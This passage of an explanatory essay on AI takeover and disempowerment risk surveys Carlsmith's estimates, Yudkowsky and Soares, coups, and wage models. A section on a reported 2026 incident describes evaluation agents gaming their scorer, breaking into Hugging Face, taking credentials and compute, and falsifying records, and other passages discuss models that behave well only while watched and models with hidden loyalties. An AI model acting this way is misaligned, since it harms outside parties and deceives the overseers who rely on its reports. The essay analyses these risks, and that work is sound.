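The fifth premise depends on how developers train these agents. They keep adjusting a model until it scores well on some measure, so it may end up pursuing whatever happens to score well. The problem is the same as in Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, except that nobody can read a trained model's instructions. Developers would probably discover most such faults before release, and Carlsmith agrees that testing, lawsuits and public anger would all push them to. They would have more trouble with a system that behaved well because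 it was being watched. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists the further precondition that some systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith thinks such pretence is possible but requires fairly specific conditions. The system would have to care about what happened after its release, and it would have to avoid being found out.

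### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith also estimated how likely the whole sequence is. He broke it into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six claims are true.

| Claim about the world by 2070 | Probability if the earlier claims hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
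| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

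An existential catastrophe, in this sense, is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, whether or not anyone dies. The fifth claim gets only 40% because people could suffer a disaster costing a trillion dollars, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, and still recover control.

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The original estimate was lower partly because he was unsure whether anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, and events have since removed much of that doubt. Setting the first two probabilities to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives a total of about 10%.

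Multiplying probabilities like this can make a risk look too small. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to come out less likely, however good the steps are. Ten premises at 90% each give only 35%. It is also hard to judge each premise as if the earlier ones were true. Someone judging the fifth must imagine that people have already let machines do a trillion dollars of damage, and ask how competent those people are likely to be. Machines might also take power even if one of the premises is false, for example if a developer with no strong incentive built a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith therefore treats the probability he gets by multiplying as a lower bound.

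Long arguments can also make a risk look too big. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Pinker accused people who worry about AI of laying out a chain of abstract reasoning and "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". A reader who finds each link plausible may forget how many of them have to be true. Using fewer premises makes this worse because it hides the links. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was used to the longer version by then. He also doubted his figure because the whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such stories are usually wrong. Another reason for doubt was that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who were already worried.

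The results of Carlsmith's sensitivity tests ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Pinker has since dismissed figures like these as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). Carlsmith more or less concedes this about the total. The breakdown into steps is more useful because it lets people find which step they disagree about.

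Many others have estimated an overall probability without breaking it down. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. AI researchers have no record of forecasting such events correctly, so the survey is poor evidence for any particular number, but it does show that the worry is common among people who know how the systems work. Alexander says most of them have no company affiliation.

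### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nearly all these numbers are far too low. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. "It" is a superintelligence made with anything like present methods. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that if researchers build superintelligence with current techniques, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

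Yudkowsky and Soares reach near-certainty mainly through the fifth premise. They argue that developers grow a model rather than design it, and so have little control over what it ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants. But people came to want sweet food and sex, and then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A superintelligence might likewise want things only distantly connected to what its developers rewarded. It would then have no use for people, but would want the resources they live on.

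Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people get only one try. Developers can test their methods on machines too weak to take over, but the first machine strong enough to do so will be in a situation that none of the tests covered. If the methods fail there, nobody will be alive to improve them.

Carlsmith's table shows how much the overall probability depends on these two claims. Someone who treats the first two of his six premises as certain and gives each of the other four a 95% probability gets an overall probability of 81%.

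MIRI supports the second premise by pointing out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any person, without studying human games. But Go, like chess, has rules that define winning, so the program could learn by playing against itself over and over. MIRI's best example is therefore the kind of problem where Pinker's point about experiment matters least.

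The claim about a single try is harder to judge. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to cause smaller disasters first, and he expects people to respond with recalls, laws and perhaps treaties. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and people have so far held back from cloning human beings. He also says this response could fail if AI improves too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents, if careful developers lose out to careless ones, or if a system behaves well only until it is strong enough not to need to. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the last of these by default. They may be right, but this is a prediction about machines that nobody has built, and they hold it with much more confidence than an analogy with evolution can justify. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) makes a similar complaint about their book.

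In a post a year after the book's publication, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) recount that Anthropic found its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. They also describe how OpenAI's agents started breaking loose inside the company in May 2026 and were attacking other companies by July. These events fit the book, but they also fit Carlsmith's prediction that failures would grow more severe and that people would manage to contain them. Telling the two views apart would require knowing whether the repairs people make after such incidents still work on much stronger systems.

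Soares is sincere in his warnings. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. MIRI still holds that governments could prevent the catastrophe if they acted aggressively enough.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The takeover argument was almost entirely theoretical when Omohundro and Bostrom made it. The best evidence from real systems so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. The main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026.

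OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can break into software through a particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. By mistake, perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

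Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers, so they spent days trying to find out how it worked and how to deceive it. Some thought that Hugging Face might hold useful clues. On July 11, after one agent found a way in, hundreds of others stopped their other work and joined it. About 700 took part. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers mattered less. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected. By METR's understanding, the cheat they had on the first night would have worked.

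This looks a lot like instrumental convergence. The agents were only trying to get a pass mark, and nobody told them to acquire anything, but they obtained other people's credentials, computing power that was not theirs and administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. Pinker's objection about domination does not answer this case, because nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents enjoyed being in charge. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack anyway. At least one refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong page about the investigation, quotes that agent calling the activity malicious in its reasoning.

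Some of the agents' behavior fits the theory less well. Under the textbook argument, a machine should protect itself, since it can't reach its goal once it stops running. Yet some agents deliberately ruined their own chances, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for ones with little budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard, so the volunteers often had little to lose and the group gained. The theory could still hold if the group, rather than each agent, was pursuing a goal. Training may also explain the behavior, since one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases.

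The agents also showed no sign of seeking lasting control over people. They falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, but the trials were small and the agents were trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst cases he found, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. This is much less serious than what Carlsmith's fourth claim describes, and less serious still than his fifth.

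Nobody knows whether the same agents would have done something worse with more at stake. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question or how training had produced the behaviour, the two questions that matter most for the takeover argument. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies from the model but says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators. The other 95% or so of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally stop Sol from helping with hacking. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Ordinary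 customers are therefore unlikely to have encountered agents quite like these, but developers run their most capable systems in their own laboratories first.

It is not clear how much credit people deserve for stopping the attack. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI says agents kept compromising its internal systems for several days after that.

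In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that machines would never do a trillion dollars of damage, even if people had built dangerous ones and wanted to use them. One of his main reasons was that he expected warning shots. But a warning helps only if people act on it. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, and developers have kept releasing more capable agents.

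## Could people lose power without any machine seizing it?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them. People could also lose power even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted, if machines did so much of the work that governments and employers no longer needed people.

This argument starts from the premise that institutions treat people as well as they do because they need them. Kings needed taxes and soldiers, factory owners needed workers, and religions needed followers to pass them on, so each had to offer people something in return. In 1918, during the First World War, the British Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, partly because it was hard to refuse men fighting in France.

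Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need from them. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on slaves, but this gave the slaves little power, because the planters could punish anyone who refused to work. People without this kind of power may still have votes, legal rights and other people's sympathy, and rich democracies look after many people whose work nobody needs, such as the very old. The dispute is largely about how long votes, rights and sympathy would last without that power.

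### Economy, state and culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people steer large institutions in two ways. They do it openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also do it without trying, because institutions run on human work and thought. A clerk may leak a document, or a policeman may decline to fire on a crowd. The paper suggests that people underrate this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it, and that AI is likely to weaken both kinds even if no AI system ever seeks power.

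Firms that replace people with cheaper machines will tend to beat firms that don't. People who lose their wages (the next section covers how far wages might fall) also lose their influence as customers. Firms could then do more of their business with one another, selling chips, electricity and data centres, and ordinary people's spending would have less effect on what the economy produces.

A state needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army. If AI systems did the work of the officials and soldiers, and AI companies paid the taxes, a government could ignore its citizens and still function. Politicians might also come to rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones. They would still sign the laws, but they might not understand them well enough to object.

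Culture is the least obvious of the three. Until now, ideas have needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it would usually run out of people to spread it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the group Forethought, doubts much of the theory but calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If machines wrote most songs and arguments and also kept people company, harmful ideas could spread without that check.

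Samuel Butler's mill owner could not destroy his engines without losing his business. Kulveit and colleagues think the same competitive pressure applies in the economy, culture and the state, so a minister or editor who insists on using people will lose out to one who uses AI.

Kulveit and colleagues say this could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need a lot of land and energy, and the institutions controlling these would have no reason to use them for people. This step in the argument is much weaker than the others. Davidson points out that an economy run by machines might be so rich that feeding everyone would cost a tiny part of its output. Whoever is in charge would still have to be willing to pay, but that requires only a little goodwill.

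### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a country's government gets most of its money by taxing wages and what people buy with them. If the country's nurses and drivers stop work for a month, the treasury loses money and the government has to negotiate.

If machines did most of the work and three AI companies paid most of the taxes, a strike by the remaining workers would cost the treasury very little. But the treasury could lose a fifth of its income if one of those companies moved its data centres abroad, so the prime minister would listen if that company threatened to leave.

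The finance minister can make things worse without bad intentions. Schools used to partly pay for themselves, because educated people earned more and paid more tax. Schools no longer bring in that revenue, so when money is short she cuts their funding before she cuts funding for the power stations that the AI companies depend on.

The companies can also use their money to influence culture. They own the systems that write the news and answer voters' questions about the budget, and they can afford to argue for lighter regulation to each voter individually. If voters are persuaded, they elect a friendlier government, which lets the companies automate more, including some of the government's own offices. That leaves fewer officials who might object. People would normally look to the state to protect them from powerful companies, but this state depends on those companies for its income.

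This story doesn't explain why voters would let this happen. Every adult still has a vote, and a party that promised to share the AI taxes equally ought to win by a landslide. The change in taxes wouldn't prevent that by itself. People would have to be talked out of voting for their own interests, or the government would have to ignore the election result. Davidson raises the problem more generally. If the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, and all three serve people fairly well today, they might help one another continue to do so. One reply in the discussion of his post is that they could just as easily go wrong together. That is true, but it shows only that gradual disempowerment is possible and gives no reason to expect it.

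People might also notice what was happening and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Millions of unemployed people who can still vote seem quite likely to interrupt that progress. But they would have to act while their votes still had influence, and if living standards rise as people slowly lose power, acting may never seem urgent.

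### The intelligence curse

Some governments already live on money that their citizens do not produce. Economists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could put every government in this position. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler whose revenue comes from oil or minerals gains little by educating people. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that get their revenue from AI to lose their reasons to invest in people in the same way.

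However, people fare very differently in different oil states. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money and most people remained extremely poor.

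Eibl and Hertog think the difference lies in how much a ruler has to fear. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, and rulers who face a credible threat of revolt tend to buy people off with clinics and schools. If this is right, the people of Oman did well because they could revolt, even though the state hardly needed their taxes. People would lose this leverage if AI surveillance and cheap armed drones made revolt hopeless, as Drago and Laine expect.

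Norway is a more hopeful example. About 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, and it has saved over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found the oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

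AI differs from oil in several ways, some of which suggest it could be worse. Even a very rich oil state needs people to staff its ministries and serve in its army, whereas advanced AI could do much of this work too. Oil runs out, which gives a ruler some reason to prepare his people for other work, while AI keeps getting better. An AI company can also build its next data centre almost anywhere, including in a country with lower taxes, whereas an oil field can't move. On the other hand, many of the countries where oil did most harm were already poor and badly governed. The United States, where the leading AI companies are based, is more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea in this respect.

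Takeover may well be the more urgent worry. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* raises this objection, arguing that AI able to automate the whole economy must already be dangerously capable. But a government could come to depend on AI profits long before machines did every job, and people who had solved the problem of takeover would still have to deal with that dependence.

### Coups without supporters

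Some of the officials and people at AI companies in these stories might gain the power that everyone else loses. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study this possibility in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They begin with the fact that nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone, because soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders and officials have to keep working for them. In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

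Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone running an AI project could secretly train its models to be loyal to him, so that military robots pass every test and then turn against the government after the army has bought them. Or a few people inside a company or government could be the only ones with access to AI that plans, persuades and breaks into computers far better than any person, and use it to build their power until a coup is easy. Such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, where plotters would normally struggle to find enough supporters.

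The first of these is some way off, because armies still have human soldiers, who can refuse orders. Secret loyalties and exclusive access could come sooner, since they require only software and a few people with access to the systems.

One set of proposals would have developers forbid their models to help with coups, let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties, and give several parties access to the most capable systems. Governments would supervise AI projects more closely, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers seems the most robust of these proposals, because a plotter would then have to corrupt every supplier. An audit may fail because nobody can yet identify a model's loyalties by examining its internals, and sharing a model that is very good at hacking gives more people the chance to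 misuse it. Some of the people these rules are meant to stop would also have to adopt them.

A person who used AI to seize power would make it much easier for the AI to take over, if the AI had aims of its own. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that this person would have to trust the AI with enormous power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check.

### Would aligned machines protect people?

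Davidson thinks that gradual disempowerment is convincing only if the machines are misaligned, or if some people gain the power that others lose. He argues that if AI systems do what their users want, they could warn people that they were losing influence, help them resist, invest for them and represent them. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and AI companies, with the best advice available, could lose control of machines that were not trying to take it.

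Jan Kulveit replied that the outcome depends on whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship. If they served the state as an institution, people might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. His example of the second outcome was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had considerable say over the money, but now he has almost none, although officials still collect it in his name.

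Another reader answered that English kings lost their power by force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and after the French executed Louis XVI, kings thought it safer to give way when asked. On this reading, the example supports the older fear that somebody takes power by force. But it also shows that a threat can be enough, because most British monarchs since then have given up power without a fight.

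A supporter of the theory suggested that rulers might also knowingly give up control if they could be rich and powerful for a hundred years before an AI system took over. A later section examines deliberate handovers of this kind. Davidson's argument is more reassuring for rulers than for everyone else. If aligned AI keeps the people at the top in charge, and they no longer need anyone below them, most people will have lost their power anyway. Their position will then depend on whether they have capable AI systems of their own, and whether any institution still has to take account of what those systems communicate on their behalf.

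Aligned AI systems might help with culture too. One reader suggested that Louis XVI's courtiers read Voltaire because hardly anyone on the king's side was as witty. AI might let a group with 1% of the money produce arguments nearly as entertaining as those of its opponents. People would then have a fair chance to hear their own side, provided the companies that control what they see agreed to show it.

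### Shareholders and aristocrats

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that people who lost their jobs to machines could not rely on wealth from owning the machines to protect them. Such owners would live on dividends, as landowners once lived on rent, and Millidge's main evidence is what happened to landowners. Europe's aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and control of the government, but within one or two hundred years they had become minor players.

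Millidge thinks this happened mainly because the new wealth came from things they didn't own. A landlord knew exactly what a farm could yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of it. He couldn't tell what a cotton mill on the same field might earn, so the mill owner kept most of the profit. Buying a share of every new business would have solved this, but nobody could do it then, and it remains hard today. In the debate over Davidson's post, a supporter of the theory noted that in 2025 most Americans had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

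Millidge supposes that newcomers take a fixed fraction *f* of the existing owners' share of the economy in each round of growth. After *n* rounds, the owners have (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> of their original share left. If *f* is 1%, their share halves in about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks *f* is probably above 50% in a fast-changing economy, which would leave the owners with less than 1% of their original share after seven rounds. Faster growth also shortens each round, so their share falls sooner.

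This argument works only if the newcomers are machines that keep what they earn. No country lets an AI system own property, and if people own all the new firms, wealth only passes from some people to others. One commenter argues that if aligned AI systems serve their owners, those owners are like aristocrats who had industrialists working loyally for them in proportion to their wealth. Such aristocrats would have kept their position. Millidge argues more convincingly that owners rarely control what they own. Shareholders already struggle to supervise human managers, and would find it harder to supervise machines that think faster than they do in industries they don't understand. Even so, he expects most people to live much better than today while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero.

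Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, questions whether that would be so bad. In a comment on the forum version of the paper posted by Kulveit (2025), he argued that the aristocracy's decline helped nearly everybody else and did not necessarily make individual aristocrats worse off, because the whole economy was growing. He argued that people could likewise trade with machines that had different aims, and that the law could protect people's property as it now protects the property of pensioners who no longer work. Barnett also thinks that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case human power is not the only thing at stake.

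He is right that losing relative power can leave people better off. A modern English baronet can't order his tenants about, but he has antibiotics and central heating. However, the French and Russian revolutions killed or exiled many nobles, and the families who still have their houses were lucky. Aristocrats could also go into business or marry into it, which would not be an option for people whom machines outperform at everything.

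The comparison with pensioners has a similar weakness. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and working people support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Machines will have no such expectation. Barnett's lawful future therefore depends on the machines, or whoever directs them, continuing to respect human property when they could get away with taking it. A critic asked him whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests, though people, unlike chimpanzees, will at least be able to write laws before machines surpass them.

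### Have people ever been in control?

The argument assumes that people have power to lose, which is open to question. Individuals have always had very little control over economies and states. Even in a democracy, a majority that wanted a particular company to turn off a particular AI model could not be sure of getting its way, and certainly not quickly, because courts and legislatures have procedures that protect companies from majorities. Companies sold cigarettes for decades after learning that smoking killed people.

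Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They say that institutions serve people only fairly well, and that AI will also pursue an institution's bad incentives more efficiently. They worry because even bad governments have so far needed living, working people. One defender of the theory wrote that the worst governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. The Khmer Rouge was a severe exception. It needed Cambodians to grow rice, and still killed or starved perhaps a quarter of them in under four years. Being needed protects people less reliably than the theory suggests, so losing that protection may also matter somewhat less. But nearly all the governments that have treated people well also needed them, and nobody knows how those governments would have behaved if they hadn't.

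### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The largest relevant study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave an individual user with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Another Claude model rated the conversations for these risks, from "none" to "severe", so that no researcher had to read people's private conversations. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and the earlier *Gradual Disempowerment*.

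| Type of harm | Conversations with severe potential for it | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | about 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Borrowed moral judgements | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions against one's own values | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The second column of figures also counts harm in conversations that the model rated only moderate, so it is not a subset of the first. Anthropic reports that mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The authors calculate that, at the rate for false beliefs, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

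In some conversations, Claude told people they were right to think spies were following them. In others, people asked it to write every message to someone they were in love with, then sent the messages and regretted it. In one summary, they say, "It wasn't me." About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

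These rates are rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale the model could still have rated many moderate cases as severe, or the reverse. The researchers probably undercounted harm, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. They also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025, and found that moderate and severe cases became more common. They could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, people had begun to confide in it more, or different people were leaving ratings.

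Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which is the most relevant finding for gradual disempowerment. Anthropic describes people as "voluntarily ceding" their judgement while Claude goes along with it, which fits the idea that people can give up control without any machine pushing for it.

That is still very far from a society that no longer needs its people, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They count a person as empowered if he sees his situation accurately and acts on his own values, even if he is in prison. By that standard, a whole nation could lose its jobs and its say in government without affecting the figures. The researchers suggest one possible link. Teams of people and AI systems may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams defer too much, more of the important work will reflect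 values that nobody on the team holds. The study did not test this, and it covered only consumer accounts.

Tax records would be a more direct test of the societal claim. Drago and Laine note that company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They say people will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when government budgets start to look more like Saudi Arabia's. But a government could first come to depend on AI companies in other ways, such as to run its army, so a normal budget would not prove that its citizens were safe.

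## What would human work be worth, and who would own the gains?

A government can fund itself by taxing wages only while someone is willing to pay for human work. The economist Wassily Leontief doubted that this would last. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he expected people to lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had on farms when tractors arrived.

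Horses stayed in work through a great deal of technical progress before engines replaced most of them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how a horse towing a barge could pull 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. Yet England's canals did not put its horses out of work, because people shipped far more goods. Railways destroyed much of the coach trade. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one by 1833. But the railways needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Engines later became good at nearly everything horses did, and by 1960 the number of horses in America had fallen 85% from its peak.

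Rising output per worker is poor evidence that workers are becoming more valuable. Leontief (1979) pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that the harvest per horse rose steadily while tractors were replacing horses, because there were fewer horses to divide by. The number of calls per telephone operator likewise rises as a company dismisses its operators.

Leontief thought people could avoid the horses' fate because, unlike horses, they can reason and vote. He wanted them to vote for shorter working hours, with the government topping up their incomes. His fears about jobs looked justified in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%, but Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that the rate later fell to 5.5% or lower several times. New technology put some people out of work and made wages less equal, but it did not steadily raise unemployment.

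### Comparative advantage

The standard reply to Leontief is the theory of comparative advantage, according to which you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. Suppose a machine can make 20 designs or 10 meals in an hour, and a person can make 1 design or 2 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 2 designs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. If the person spends five hours cooking 10 meals instead of making 5 designs, a machine that was cooking can spend an hour making 20 designs instead. Together they make 15 more designs and just as many meals.

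The person therefore has a job, but it may not pay much. If a machine-hour rents for *r*, a machine can make a meal for *r*/10, and no employer will pay a person more than that per meal. Someone who makes 2 meals an hour can earn at most *r*/5, which is $10 when *r* is $50. If machines multiply until *r* is $5, it is $1. The person has a comparative advantage in meals the whole time. (Norbert Wiener's warning that machines would drag down the pay of anyone competing with them was much the same idea.)

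A dollar an hour may be less alarming than it looks, because cheap machines also make meals cheap. How much this helps depends largely on how much of what people buy is made from things that machines cannot make cheaper, such as land. If machine time is the only cost, a meal costs 50 cents when *r* is $5, and an hour's pay buys two meals, as it did before. If each meal also needs $1 of ingredients, an hour's pay buys about 1.7 meals when *r* is $50 but only two-thirds of a meal when *r* is $5.

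The economist and blogger Noah Smith thinks *r* might never fall very far. In his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines a unit of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 an hour, but it still makes sense to send the patient to her, because the computing power produces more in engineering. Smith argues that building more computers would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for them, which would keep their price up.

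This works only if there is always another $2,000 engineering job for a computer to do. Once there are enough computers to do all those jobs, the next computer goes to the clinic. Smith expects valuable uses to multiply as fast as computers do, which may be true, but comparative advantage does not guarantee it.

Smith also says that the argument works only if something limits AI but not people. A shortage of chips would count, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too. Horses lost out partly because they competed with motor vehicles for city land and for their owners' time. He therefore wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

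### Korinek and Suh's race

Economists have built models to work out how far wages might fall. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat work as a collection of tiny tasks, which they rank by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. At any given time, machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one helps little without the others. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formula for output reduces to

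*Y* = *A* ÷ [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*]

as long as labour is scarce. Here *K* is capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment of every kind, *L* is labour, and *A* is the level of technology. Employers pay workers what one more worker would add to output. The table shows what the model gives with ten units of capital for each unit of labour and *A* set to 1. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, as opposed to the part paid to owners of capital.

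| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. Later, wages fall as too many people crowd into too few tasks. Once machines can do about 91% of tasks, there is too little human-only work for everyone. Some people then have to do work that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital. Most of the fall in wages comes before this point, while nearly a tenth of all tasks still need a person.

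People can also save and build more machines, which makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. As long as some tasks always remain for people, the model with Korinek and Suh's numbers gives these results:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run.
- Wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, if machines take over 9% a year.
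- Above 18% a year, investment cannot keep up, and wages fall to the level of *A* and stay there.

So wages can collapse even if machines never learn to do everything, as Korinek also explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In the first, machines steadily learn harder tasks, but there are always some they can't do, and wages grow at about the pace of the past century. In the second, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise a little and then collapse before then, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. In the third, machines need only five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones, so wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year. By their formula and starting values, a collapse cuts wages by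 almost two-thirds.

Nobody knows whether some human tasks will always be beyond machines, so the model cannot show which of these futures to expect. Korinek and Suh think none will, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. In one extension of their model, a tenth of income goes to the owners of resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, and wages peak after about ten years even in the first future. In another, AI speeds up research, so *A* keeps rising and wages rise with it. They did not combine the two effects in one model.

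### Restrepo's ceiling

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from the far end, with a world where AGI exists and computing power can do any kind of work. The amount of computing power, *Q*, grows without limit. If it takes *c* units of computing to replace a worker, her employer will never pay her more than *A* × *c*, where *A* is now what one more unit of computing would produce. This is the same ceiling as *r*/5 in the meal example. In the simplest version of his model, total output becomes

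*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

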